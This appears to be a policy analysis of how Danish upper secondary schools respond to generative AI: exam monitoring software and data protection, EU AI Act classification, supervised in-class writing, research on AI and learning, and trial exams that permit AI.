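Jakob Sølvhøj, a left-wing member of parliament, asked the education minister, Merete Riisager, to guarantee that the exam monitoring program would not collect sensitive data it did not need. She replied in Undervisningsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål 271 (Alm. del)* (2019) that monitoring would run from the start of the exam until the student handed in the answer. The program would register web addresses and active programs, and would photograph the screen at intervals and whenever it changed a lot. Sølvhøj also asked how she would keep outsiders from accessing the data. She replied in Undervisningsministeriet's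 *Svar på spørgsmål 272 (Alm. del)* (2019) that the security measures followed ISO 27001, an international standard.

Alexander Nørup took the program apart, and his *Analyse* (2019) set out which data it extracted from a student's computer and how often, with instructions for repeating the work. The analysis reached parliament. Before a round of mock exams, thousands of students planned to refuse to install the program, Skolporten reported. About 8,000 students did install it for the final test in March 2019, according to the lawyer Strand in *The Danish DPA passes severe criticism due to incomplete risk assessment*.

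Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, found that the ministry's Agency for IT and Learning had not taken security measures in that test that matched the risk to the students whose data it was handling. It also commented on the use of real data at the testing stage. The authority expressed "severe criticism" in 2020, and the ministry shelved the program, according to Rasmussen.

The ministry had probably given up on a compulsory program of its own before then. Its May 2019 model notice for schools has a placeholder for the name of the private company that stores the monitoring data, which makes sense only if the ministry expected schools to buy their own tools. If so, the authority's criticism ended a project already in serious difficulty after the students' protests.

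| | Den Digitale Prøvevagt (2019) | ExamCookie (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The ministry | A private company |
| Screenshots | At intervals and after large changes | At random intervals, after changes and when a program opens |
| Web addresses and active programs | Yes | Yes |
| Copied material, background programs and network connections | Not in the minister's description | Yes, though schools can leave some of these out |
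| Recording stops | When the student hands in the answer | When the exam time ends or the student closes the program on leaving early |

The program that schools use today therefore seems to record more than the ministry's program, which caused a revolt. The authority had criticised how the ministry managed the risks, and dropping the program did not settle the separate question of whether schools should monitor students at all. The change mainly moved responsibility from the one agency that would have answered for the program's design in 2019 to each school, which in 2026 answers for a product it has bought.

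According to Politiken, Danske Gymnasier chair Maja Bødtcher-Hansen welcomed monitoring in August because students are not on an equal footing when schools do it differently. But schools with the same program can still monitor differently, which fits poorly with the purpose of the new measure. Gefion told its students that a school can have the list of background programs switched off, and the company collects network data only for some of its customers. The August package does not seem to have come with a common specification, although Birgitte Vedersø had called for shared guidelines in 2023, before her expert group began its work.

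### Students' data on students' own computers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a school needs a legal basis for recording what students do. Consent is a poor basis because it has to be voluntary, and a student who refuses cannot sit the exam. Some schools have still asked students to sign a consent form.

Heunicke's predecessor, Mattias Tesfaye, told parliament in Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Svar på alm. del* (2024) that the consent form was unnecessary, because students have to take the exams to complete their education and monitoring can be a condition for taking them. Schools instead rely on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to process personal data when its official tasks require it. They can do so as long as their local rules mention monitoring, because the exam order makes them responsible for preventing cheating.

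The general power to monitor exams also covers students' own laptops. Astrid Carøe, the member who put the question, had asked specifically about these, and Tesfaye cited that power without setting a separate rule for them. She also asked how schools could avoid seeing anything else on the computer, and he mostly described procedures schools must follow. The school is the *data controller*, the body legally responsible for the data. It must assess the risks, weigh the collection of data against its purpose, and sign a contract that limits what the supplier may collect.

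A contract cannot stop a screenshot from capturing a private message that pops up during the exam. In practice, students have to do much of the work of protecting their privacy. Gefion tells them to empty the clipboard, delete their browser history, hide their bookmarks and move or rename private files on the desktop. They can also create a separate user profile for exams. If the program still captures something sensitive, ExamCookie advises the student to ask the school to delete it.

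Students cannot realistically refuse. Gefion warns that a student expelled for refusing will typically have to wait a year to take the exam again. The GDPR gives people a right to object to processing on this legal basis, but a school can reject the objection if it has compelling reasons to continue.

Datatilsynet has not banned exam monitoring, but it has repeatedly found fault with how institutions do it. On 16 May 2019 it criticised Fredericia Gymnasium's use of ExamCookie. Other schools then stopped using the program, including Falkonergården in Frederiksberg, whose head planned to start using it again in 2023. The follow-up was fairly limited. According to Tesfaye, the company behind the program said orally that it had adjusted the product, mainly by changing how much data it processed. The ministry's IT agency told the school leaders' associations about this in October 2022, more than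 three years after the decision, and urged schools to assess the risks themselves.

Rasmussen reported that by 2023 the schools using ExamCookie had the authority's approval. But Rungsted Gymnasium's *Fornyet risikovurdering vedr. ExamCookie* mentions new criticism of schools' use of the program in a decision of 19 May 2024. The school revised its risk assessment in response.

The IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) used a more intrusive system, ProctorExam, for online exams. Students showed identification to a camera, and the university recorded their screens and checked for phones or other people in the room. Datatilsynet concluded in January 2021 that the university had acted correctly but gave it four pieces of advice, according to ITU's *Datatilsynet*. ABC Nyheter's *Digital eksamensvakt er lovlig* (2026) reported in November that Norway's data protection authority had also accepted digital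 invigilation of home exams at a private college in Oslo.

These cases don't show that a Danish school may go equally far. A camera may be the only way to supervise an exam taken at home, where there is no invigilator. In an exam hall with staff and a filtered network, the school already has other ways to supervise, and it has to justify each further kind of data it collects by what that data adds.

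DGS, the students' association, made a similar objection in 2023. Its chair at the time, Madeleine Steenberg Williams, told Gymnasieskolen that installing surveillance on students' private computers intruded on their privacy and showed little trust in young people. She said schools already had invigilators and limited internet access, and should look at why students cheat. The teachers' union disagreed. Its chair, Tomas Kepler, thought monitoring would protect the validity of exams and was not worried as long as schools met the authority's requirements.

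The ministry's legal reply is sound but narrower than the question Williams raised, since a school can have a valid legal basis for monitoring and still collect more data than it needs. Her point about existing safeguards is weaker now that a student can get a full essay from a chatbot in seconds. DGS welcomed the August package, including the monitoring, which suggests that it no longer sees monitoring as the main problem. A sensible compromise would be to keep collecting screenshots and web addresses, drop the categories of data that rarely prove anything, and lend a school computer to any student who doesn't want the program on their own computer.

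### When does monitoring count as high-risk AI?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include, under Annex III, AI systems intended for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Exam monitoring software is therefore high-risk in principle, but only if it meets the Act's definition of AI, which roughly means that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows fixed rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act.

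During China's national college entrance exam in June 2026, AI systems in exam rooms picked out unusual behaviour on camera and made video clips for supervisors to review, The Korea Times reported. Such a system would count as high-risk AI in an EU school, even though a person makes the final decision.

By contrast, a program that only takes a screenshot every minute or so and stores it for a teacher infers nothing. The same is true if it also compares web addresses with a list of forbidden sites. ExamCookie is harder to classify because it also sorts the data after the exam. It is probably outside the Act's high-risk category if it sorts by fixed rules, but probably inside if it uses a trained model to pick out suspicious screenshots.

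The company tells students that it uses no automated decisions or profiling. Its system could still be high-risk under the Act, even if it only flags students for a person to check. But if it does no profiling, it might qualify for an exemption, which the Act allows for some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks but never for those that profile people.

Schools have until 2 December 2027 to find out. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems, according to Gernandt & Danielsson's *G&D Monthly Digest September 2026* (2026). The first large exam round under the rules will be in summer 2028. Automated exam monitoring will have to be transparent, leave an audit trail and allow meaningful human oversight, according to FE News' *The Rise of 'Invisible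 Cheating'*. A school signing a contract for several years should ask the supplier now how the sorting works and whether a later update could add AI to a program bought without it.

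## Does writing more at school help students learn?

Writing at school probably helps students who would otherwise have a chatbot do the work, as long as a teacher guides them and they can't use a chatbot there. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. A few Danish schools moved written work into the school day in 2015–16, years before ChatGPT, and students were more positive about it than teachers. Newer experiments suggest that students learn less when AI saves them effort, but few of these involve essays.

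The ministry's official reasons for its appeal were insight into students' work, better feedback and more accurate grading. Heunicke had been blunter in June, when he said, according to B.T., that schools could not go on giving students homework and believing that they sat at home and did it. Between them, the minister and the ministry wanted to prevent cheating, grade fairly and teach students to write, but one lesson rarely does all three well. Having students write in silence without internet access makes cheating hard and lets the teacher see what each student can do alone, but students may learn more when they discuss their drafts.

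### Where the hours come from

In Danish schools, each subject with written assignments has a pool of hours called *fordybelsestid*, based on how long an average student should need for the work. The teacher divides these hours among the year's essays and reports. Students have mostly been free to choose where and when to spend them. A head teacher moves writing to school by turning some of the hours into sessions with a teacher in the room.

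If an essay is allotted eight hours and the teacher wants half of them spent at school, those four hours take up nearly three lessons. This assumes 90-minute lessons, which the chair of Danske Gymnasier described as the usual length in HeadTopics' *Gymnasieforsamling debuterer med krav om ændringer efter AI-indtoget*. The allotted time stays the same, but students can no longer choose when to do half of the work. In a class of 28, a teacher who spends a whole lesson going round the room has about three minutes for each student.

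Some schools have gone much further than this. In the school year 2015/16, nine upper secondary schools tried out new ways of planning the school day in a ministry project. The consultancy's evaluation, Rambøll's *En ny skolehverdag* (2016), describes three that moved written work into school:

- Rybners Gymnasium moved all the hours in the first year, and all the hours in English, marketing and business economics in the second.
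- Mariagerfjord Gymnasium moved between half and all of them in the first year, and a third in the second.
- EUC Nordvest moved 30% in every subject in both years.

None of the three marked special writing lessons in the timetable. Teachers decided when to use the time. One head preferred this because students didn't have to write at a fixed hour every week whether or not the subject called for it.

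Teachers spent more time on marking because they gave feedback while students wrote and still marked the finished essays in the traditional way. They doubted that the final marking was worth much but found it hard to stop, partly because students expected it. A school that wants more supervised writing without more teaching hours will probably first have to decide whether to keep the final marking.

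If a teacher takes the time for writing from ordinary lessons instead, less is left for discussion and explanation, and students do more of the reading at home. Svendborg Gymnasium's *Lektiekatalog* tells students to expect about an hour of homework a day. A chatbot can summarise a chapter as easily as it can write an essay, so students may write their own essays in class but read summaries at home instead of the assigned chapters.

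Some time in the school year goes unused. Before the trial, 47% of students at the nine schools had cancelled or moved lessons at least every other week, and 39% of those affected rarely or never used cancelled lessons for schoolwork on their own. HF-Centret Efterslægten sent students with a cancelled lesson to a study hall staffed by teachers and registered them as present. One student thought more people did the work because they stayed at school, but Rambøll's survey could not confirm this. Other schools scheduled large written assignments during the exam period, when many students have free days.

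Heunicke said in June that his plans would cost money, mainly for external examiners and other exam expenses, but he did not yet know how much. None of the reports on the August package mentions money for supervised writing. A school head who follows the ministry's appeal therefore has to pay for the supervised hours from the existing budget.

### What students and teachers noticed

Students reported getting more help after their schools moved written work into school. Rambøll surveyed 78 of them before and after the change. The number who had planned support when they started their latest assignment rose from 24 to 38, and the number who got no help at all fell from 18 to 9. Only the rise in help with starting was statistically significant at the usual level. In interviews, students said they understood the task better and began earlier instead of at the last minute. One admitted never reading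 the teacher's comments on the previous essay when feedback came only at the end.

Qvortrup and colleagues found that many students have trouble starting a task without AI, so help with starting may matter more now. A teacher in the room can get them started.

Teachers were less impressed. Of the 71 who answered, the largest group was usually neutral about the results.

| After the move, students ... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
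|---|---|---|---|
| understand the requirements better | 35 | 30 | 6 |
| hand in better work | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| hand in more of their assignments | 30 | 30 | 11 |
| have a more positive attitude to written work | 30 | 32 | 9 |
| feel more like writing | 25 | 36 | 10 |
| work more independently | 21 | 32 | 18 |

Independence came last, which is a problem for a minister who wants to protect students' ability to think for themselves. Students with a teacher nearby may ask for help instead of working out the answer. But in 2016 the alternative was struggling alone at home. Students at home now often use a chatbot, so the same lesson would probably compare better today.

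These figures are weak evidence. The comparison group had only 18 students, the schools had volunteered, and Rambøll itself warned readers to treat the statistics with great caution. The evaluation also measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the students wrote better in an exam.

### Homework in a different room

DGS's chair, Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, warned in August that schools might simply move the work from home to school. Some teachers in the trial had already done something like this. They let students do their usual assignments in class and answered their questions, without changing how they taught writing. One head said that students whose written hours had all moved to school were unhappy. They got less help from teachers, had no less to do at home and would have preferred to move somewhat fewer hours.

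The ministry does not appear to have answered DGS directly, but its reasons for the measure also serve as a reply. Even if the assignment stays the same, a teacher can see how students work when they write in class and can step in before the essay is finished. Heunicke would add that many students were not really doing the homework.

Both views are right, but about different students. Students who used to paste in a chatbot's paragraphs gain from writing the same essay at school, even if the teacher only keeps order. Students who wrote conscientiously at home gain only if the teaching improves, and otherwise lose the freedom to choose when and where they write. Only a minority in EVA's survey often had AI write whole sections, so the second group is probably larger, and the objection deserves serious attention.

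Teachers in the trial had good ideas for improving their teaching. One stopped asking for "an account, an analysis and an interpretation" and instead taught students what each part should contain and how to structure it. Another had students hand in an unfinished text, gave them detailed comments and asked for a final version. A third gave students specific things to look for in each other's drafts, such as whether the text had an introduction and a conclusion. All three ideas take time to plan, and the schools' leaders mostly left teachers to work it out themselves.

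### Does it prevent cheating?

Writing in class prevents cheating only if students can't use a chatbot there. The ministry refers to "controlled conditions" but doesn't define them. It requires monitoring during exams but not lessons, and students can get around a network filter by connecting a laptop to a phone. Tårnby Gymnasium keeps ChatGPT out with a trolley of old computers, according to the headline of Gymnasieskolen's *Tårnby Gymnasium holder ChatGPT ude med en vogn gamle computere*.

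Time limits create another gap in supervision. Some students in the 2015–16 trial found it hard to finish in class, so several teachers let them polish the text at home, which was harmless then. Now a student can have a chatbot rewrite the whole essay in a minute and hand it in as supervised work. Teachers could solve most of this problem by collecting a copy at the end of the lesson and comparing it with the final version.

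American teachers have moved in the same direction. About 400 responded when The New York Times asked how AI was changing their teaching of writing, according to The Telegraph India's *Life Skills*, which carried the article. Many of those who had moved writing into class were relieved that they no longer had to guess which texts came from a chatbot, though teachers who answer such a request probably feel strongly about the subject. Jessica Binney, who teaches English north of New York City, now has students write by hand or in a locked browser. She has given up papers of three to five pages and regrets the loss of depth. A 90-minute lesson suits a short text much better than an essay that takes a week of reading and rewriting.

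### Does it make grades fairer?

The strongest argument for supervised writing is that it helps teachers set marks. A teacher who sets a year mark for written work has to know what the student can do. Danske Gymnasier said in May that AI use at home had made this too hard, which was one of its reasons for wanting to merge the written and oral year marks. A few supervised texts a year would give the teacher something to compare the homework with.

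Skanderborg Gymnasium concluded from its own work with an AI chatbot that it makes less sense to give students graded writing to do at home that counts towards a year mark. Teachers could instead assess students only in the classroom and use writing at home for learning. Students would then have little to gain from cheating at home, although a tired student might still let a chatbot do an ungraded exercise.

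Skanderborg's division also avoids a conflict in the ministry's reasoning. The more a teacher helps with a text, the less it shows about what the student can do alone. If a teacher uses the same lesson for feedback and grading, they either hold back useful advice or grade their own suggestions. Schools would do better to tell students in advance which sessions will be graded.

Nobody seems to have measured whether grades become more accurate when students write more at school. A school could check whether the gap between written year marks and exam grades narrows in classes that do.

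### What experiments say about AI and learning

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The evidence did not show whether any gains last. Only 10 of the 52 studies involved American schoolchildren or their teachers, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). The newest studies of academic results mostly concern science and programming.

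The field experiment mentioned most often took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version, built with teachers' input, that gave hints instead of answers. The control group used the textbook and other traditional resources, according to the Wharton business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

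KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than a control group but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and scored about the same as the control group on the test. The researchers concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

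All the students in the Turkish experiment practised in a classroom, so the experiment provides no evidence that working in a classroom helps by itself. It does support keeping ordinary chatbots out of practice time, at home or at school. Danish students who write at school with ChatGPT open would not be working under the same conditions as the Turkish control group, which practised without a chatbot.

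Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes a study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that followed 27,000 pupils aged 12 to 18 in China. After six months, pupils who used AI had homework scores 18% higher than before, and their average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. In exams, they scored 20% below classmates who did not use it. The loss was concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework, while those who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so some of the gap may be due to other differences between the two groups.

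The other study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026), uses ten years of data from an online mathematics platform rather than students' own accounts. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31.3%, while the time 5th-graders spent did not detectably change. Walker and colleagues note that students also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The pandemic or a general decline in students' ability should have affected both kinds of problem, so it is difficult to explain the pattern by either.

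### From mathematics to Danish essays

Once a student has the answer to an equation, there is nothing left to practise, but a student with a chatbot's essay outline still has to choose points, argue for them and put them into words. Findings about mathematics may therefore not apply to essay writing. The good results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of AI tutoring in British classrooms, may likewise not carry over to subjects without answers that someone can check.

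The experiment closest to a school essay suggests the opposite of the Turkish one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing about 500 words on it. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. Everyone then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a new essay, all without aids.

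| Outcome without AI | Without AI access earlier | With AI access earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Test the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 percentage points higher |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 percentage points higher |
| Essay a week later | – | 0.24 standard deviations better |

Most students who used AI had it explain things, and they spent more of their time reading and less writing. Those who had it write the essay handed in better texts that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This is weak evidence at best, because only 9% of the AI users did this, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to work that way.

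The students in this experiment worked under supervision, with their phones put away, and their pay depended on how well they did. At home, a student can take the chatbot's text after five minutes and stop working. The Chinese results also suggest that the harm comes largely from students spending less time on the work. If so, writing at school is valuable partly because students can't leave early. The experiment is also somewhat encouraging for schools in practice, since hardly anyone in the group without AI access broke the rule against using it while supervised.

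Other experiments outside mathematics are less favourable to AI. In Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, over 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools read short history texts and took a test three days later. They did better if they had taken notes than if they had relied on a chatbot alone. About a quarter of those who could both take notes and use the chatbot copied its text into their notes. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* reported that middle-school pupils in Brazil who used AI for a creative task lost their advantage when researchers took the AI away, and the heaviest users then did worse than pupils who had never had it.

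It is fairly safe to apply the general lesson to Danish essays, that students who skip the thinking learn less of what it would have taught them. But the figures don't carry over, so there is no reason to expect writing at school to raise grades in written Danish by 17%. A half-hour experiment also can't show how three years of essays affect a teenager's writing. The studies also don't settle whether a teacher should ban AI from the session or allow it for explanations.

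A large Danish school could test this by drawing lots between its first-year classes, moving half the written hours into school for some of them, and comparing results in the written exam, where external examiners would not know which class a student came from. Comparing different schools would be misleading because the measure is voluntary, and schools that choose to move many hours differ from those that move none.

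### Students who need more time or quiet

Writing in class can help students who have nowhere quiet to work or whose parents can't support them with an essay. One teacher in the 2015–16 trial had the impression that students who struggled with writing benefited most. But a head at one of the schools said some students found it hard to concentrate in a classroom and would rather work at home.

Fixed lesson lengths are also hard on slow writers. A student who needs a quarter more time than others takes almost two hours to finish a 90-minute task, so the next lesson starts before they are done. Schools could set a shorter task for everyone or let these students continue in a staffed study hall like the one at HF-Centret Efterslægten.

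Dyslexic students often depend on programs that read text aloud, suggest words or turn speech into writing. Old computers may not run these programs, and network filters may block the online ones. Some now include generative AI, which the exam order excludes even as a special aid. Schools can allow it in ordinary lessons, but students also need practice with the tools they can use in the exam.

The easiest arrangement is to let students who need extra time finish at home. The teacher then has less reliable evidence of their ability than of their classmates' ability, and students who use the extra time honestly are more likely than their classmates to be suspected of cheating.

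## Should some exams allow AI?

Some exams should probably allow AI, mainly long papers that students write at least partly at home and later discuss with examiners, because nobody can enforce a ban at home. Denmark has set up trials with AI in marketing, in English, and in a paper that stx students write in their second year. Only the marketing trial seems to have a published evaluation. Teachers and most students liked the new exam, but the average grade was at least one point higher than before, and nobody knows why.

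### The marketing trial

Hhx students who take marketing (*afsætning*) at A level can normally face two exams, a written one at school and an individual oral one. In June 2024 the agency (STUK) invited schools to replace both with a product exam, one of the types the expert group had suggested that spring. The grade would have a weight of 2 on students' certificates (STUK, 2024).

Ten schools took part in summer 2025, with 19 classes and 492 students. Students in each class wrote reports on a common topic as part of the course, almost always in groups. A group of three or four could hand in up to 24 pages. Students could use generative AI but did not have to. At the exam they presented the report and discussed it with their teacher and an external examiner, who also considered how they had worked, including any use of AI. Each student received an individual grade for the report and oral performance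 combined.

The agency paid VIVE, a public research centre, to evaluate the trial. *Evaluering af prøveforsøg* (Strandby, Kjer and colleagues, 2026) found that 92% of the students who answered the survey had used AI for the report. Of these, 84% had used it for research and ideas, 36% to improve the language, 34% for code or data and 30% to structure the text. Most students (88%) thought AI could improve the report, and only 12% thought AI made it harder to show their own skills. Overall, 69% said the exam had worked well for them.

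Teachers were also positive. On average, they disagreed that AI made it harder to judge a student's own performance, rating their agreement at 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. One teacher said it was no great problem if AI had written parts of a report, as long as the student understood the content and could explain it. Group work caused more complaints than AI did, and 58% of students felt that the examiners had given little or no individual assessment of their own part of the report.

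One of the trial's aims was to reduce cheating, but students were split on whether it had. While 28% thought the new exam made it harder to cheat with AI, 27% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Many may have found the question hard to answer because what had been the most obvious way to cheat with AI was now allowed.

These opinions come from only 162 of the 492 students and from 17 of the 18 teachers, at schools that had volunteered. Their classes had followed the trial curriculum for less than a year, which could have made the exam seem more confusing or more exciting than it would be as a permanent arrangement.

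### Why were the grades so high?

| Marketing A at the ten schools | Oral average | Written average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exams, 2023 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary exams, 2024 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Final year marks, 2024 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Trial exam, 2025 | 7.5 (joint grade) | 7.5 (joint grade) |

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten schools. The schools were not unusually strong in 2024, when their written average matched that of other hhx schools and their oral average was 0.6 lower. But they may have entered their best classes, and Strandby and colleagues could not check this.

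AI could have raised grades by improving students' reports. Examiners told the evaluators that they agreed on a rough grade for the report before the oral exam, and that the student's performance in the exam then raised or lowered it. A better report therefore meant a higher starting grade. Group work could have had a similar effect, since a weak student would start with the grade for a report that stronger classmates helped write.

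A trial in adult education suggests that AI does not fully explain the higher grades. VIVE also evaluated a new mathematics exam in which adult students could use translation programs but not text-generating AI such as ChatGPT. The average grade was also about one point higher than in the ordinary exam. The mathematics exam was quite different, but it shows that grades can rise in a trial without chatbots, perhaps because volunteers are enthusiastic or examiners are generous with a new format.

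The agency changed the trial before repeating it because it was concerned about the grades. According to STUK's *Fortsættelse af forsøg med prøven afsætning A, hhx* (2026), all groups will write about the same centrally set case in 2027, with about 15 lessons and 10 hours of *fordybelsestid* for the report. Some classes will have a group oral exam and others an individual one, both with about 30 minutes per student.

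The new design may show whether group exams inflate grades, but schools choose which version they want, so the two sets of classes could differ from the start. The design is also meant to show how AI affects grades, but it cannot do so because students are allowed to use AI in both versions. The agency would need some classes, ideally chosen at random, to write the same report without AI, and it would still have to trust them not to use it.

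*Afskærmning eller nytænkning i en AI-tid* (2025), an article on social studies, proposes replacing the subject's six-hour written exam and its oral exam with one project that allows AI. The proposal draws on the hhx marketing exam trial and on upper secondary schools in Iceland.

### The English trial

The agency announced a trial in August 2025 that would let stx students use AI in their oral English exam and remove most digital aids from the written one. According to STUK's *Forsøg med prøverne i engelsk A (stx)* (2025), up to 15 schools could join with two third-year classes each. At about 25 students per class, that is at most roughly 750 students. The agency does not appear to have published how many took part.

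For the oral exam, students had an hour to prepare with any aid, including generative AI, but were not allowed to communicate with other people. The exam lasted 30 minutes, and the student's presentation, which a chatbot could easily draft, took up only seven. In the conversation that followed, students received an extract from a text they already knew and had to read it aloud, analyse it and relate it to the exam question. Students who had only memorised a chatbot's script would probably have struggled with this part.

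Letting students go online to use a chatbot also brings back a weakness of the internet exams that began in 2008. An invigilator has to tell whether a student is using a chatbot or breaking the rules by messaging a friend.

The written exam, on 22 May 2026, had two parts. In the first, students did three grammar tasks and a piece of free writing with pen and paper and no aids. In the second, they wrote an essay of 750 to 1,000 words on a computer, in a closed text field with no spell check or way to paste text. The ordinary essay is 900 to 1,200 words. The agency had seen good results from handwritten exams in languages that students start from scratch, and wanted to know whether such exams would work in English.

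Tesfaye, then still education minister, defended both halves of the trial in a statement reported in AFP's *Denmark to pilot AI use in high school English exams* (2025). He said that students needed to be ready for the world they would meet after school, but that some language skills were best tested without computers, which limited cheating and helped students develop their own style.

The agency planned to compare grades and reports of suspected cheating with those from the ordinary exams, and to ask schools about their experience. No results seem to have come out by early December 2026. When they do, it will be hard to tell how much AI mattered in the oral exam, because the agency shortened the presentation and added the text extract at the same time.

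### Do the trials continue under Heunicke?

The marketing trial most likely continues. Schools had to sign up by 16 February 2026, before Heunicke took office, and the classes that joined are now in their final year. Participation is binding on the schools, and none of the reports on the August package mentions cancelling the trial. Heunicke could still cancel it, but he would have to give those classes a different exam at short notice.

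The English trial does not seem to have a second round. In June 2025, Danske Gymnasier welcomed the trial with the *studieretningsopgave*, the second-year stx paper, which it said the minister had already started. The number of schools and the results do not appear to be public.

Heunicke's statements are consistent with both outcomes. His June criticism, reported by B.T., concerned only certain types of exam, which might not include one designed around AI. But his October warning about AI as a shortcut, also in B.T., would apply to a group that lets a chatbot write its 24-page marketing report.

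### What schools and teachers propose

Danske Gymnasier wants AI in more exams, while the teachers' union GL wants it in fewer. They agree that students should be open about using it in major papers.

In June 2025, Danske Gymnasier proposed a trial of declared AI use in both the planning and the writing of the SRP. The association also asked for a compulsory subject in digital technology, more training for teachers, and trials of four types of exam that allow AI. Only 10.6% of the students who completed stx in 2024 had taken informatics.

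The association made further demands in May 2026, according to an article that HeadTopics republished. GL responded to the August package with two proposals, Orie reported for CNN.

| | Ordinary rules | Danske Gymnasier | GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major papers | No AI | Trial of declared AI use in the SRP | Students must declare AI use |
| Preparation for oral exams | No AI | AI allowed | No AI |
| Written exams | Typically five hours, with some aids but no AI | Two hours, without aids | Not among its August proposals |
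| Year marks | Separate marks for written and oral work | One mark per subject | Not among its August proposals |

GL and the association disagree mainly about preparation for oral exams. GL's position is workable when students prepare for an hour under supervision at school, but not when they prepare at home. The association's position avoids that problem but makes it harder for examiners to find out what a student knows without the chatbot.

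GL's proposed duty to declare AI use makes sense only if the ministry first allows some uses, such as finding ideas or correcting language. Under the current rules, a student who declares having used AI in an SSO admits to cheating. The union has not clearly decided whether the ministry should allow such uses.

Danske Gymnasier has become stricter about aids in written exams. In 2025 it wanted students to have access to Lex, a Danish online encyclopedia, in every written exam. A year later it wanted students to write without any aids, including their own notes. The current rules set almost no limit on the notes and other material students may store on their computers, according to Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Hjælpemiddeloversigt til gymnasiale prøver* (2026).

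The chair, Maja Bødtcher-Hansen, argued that the most important thing was for students to show they could write a coherent text on their own. She added that a two-hour exam was easier to practise for in 90-minute lessons. But it also leaves little time to plan and revise a longer text, so those skills would depend even more on papers written at home.

### What the universities do

Many students go on to universities with looser rules. Copenhagen Business School (CBS) has allowed AI in bachelor's projects and master's theses since spring 2024. It made AI the default in take-home exams for compulsory courses in autumn 2025, and CBS's *GenAI and Exams* schedules the same change for all other courses in autumn 2026. Teachers can opt out, and CBS still bans AI in written exams on campus. CBS had found that having several sets of rules left students and staff unsure what was allowed, and it considered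 a complete ban impractical.

An hhx student who could not use AI in an ordinary exam in June can use it to write a take-home paper at CBS a few months later.

In autumn 2024, Aarhus University also began to allow AI in all exams except those whose rules exclude it. Many of its programmes have since reconsidered. In autumn 2025 the university newspaper, Omnibus, asked the boards that run the programmes what they had changed, and 13 replied in time for its article *Artificial intelligence forces several degree programmes at Aarhus University to change exams*.

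| Programme at Aarhus | Old exam | New exam |
|---|---|---|
| Political science (public administration) | Three-day written paper | Oral exam |
| Master's in IT (one subject) | 72-hour take-home paper | Two-hour exam on campus |
| Business development and technology | 72-hour take-home paper | Take-home paper with oral defence |
| Psychology (three major subjects) | Short take-home papers | Exams on campus |

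Business administration, one of the university's largest programmes, has largely dropped take-home papers that have no oral part. Where it still uses take-home papers, the oral part counts most. Other programmes have done less. In the natural sciences, the board adjusted about 30 of some 300 course descriptions for spring 2026, partly because of AI. The arts programmes had made few changes while they waited for a larger reform.

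Keld Lars Bak, who chairs one of the technical boards, told Omnibus that students could now give a chatbot the exam question and get a complete answer, so teachers risked grading the AI instead of the student. He would still generally allow AI in exams with an oral part. In October 2025 the university's education committee agreed that the general position needed adjusting for spring 2026.

The universities' experience gives some support to both sides in the Danish school debate. CBS shows that a large institution can allow AI by default in take-home exams, but its rules don't show that those exams still measure what students can do. Aarhus tried a similar default, and several programmes then decided that a take-home paper alone, the format of the SSO until August 2026, was no longer a good enough test.

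### The case for allowing AI

Supporters often argue that students will use AI in further study and at work, so an exam without it tests them under artificial conditions. In Danske Gymnasier's *Medlemsundersøgelse om AI* (2025), some heads said that schools were behind in preparing students for this. The survey also found that 96% of school managements encouraged teachers to look for ways to use AI in lessons.

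Schools need not allow AI in every exam. They can teach students to use a chatbot without letting them use it when they are graded, much as children learn arithmetic before they get a calculator. Even CBS expects its students to write some exams without AI. The argument that exams should resemble real work is stronger for a marketing report, which is similar to a task in a company, than for an essay meant to test whether a student can write.

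A stronger argument is that rules should be enforceable. If schools cannot detect AI in a paper written at home, the ban mainly restrains students who obey it. Those students compete with classmates who used AI, and teachers spend time suspecting students of cheating. Teachers in the marketing trial leaned towards agreeing that allowing AI reduced suspicion of cheating, rating the statement 3.6 out of 5 on average.

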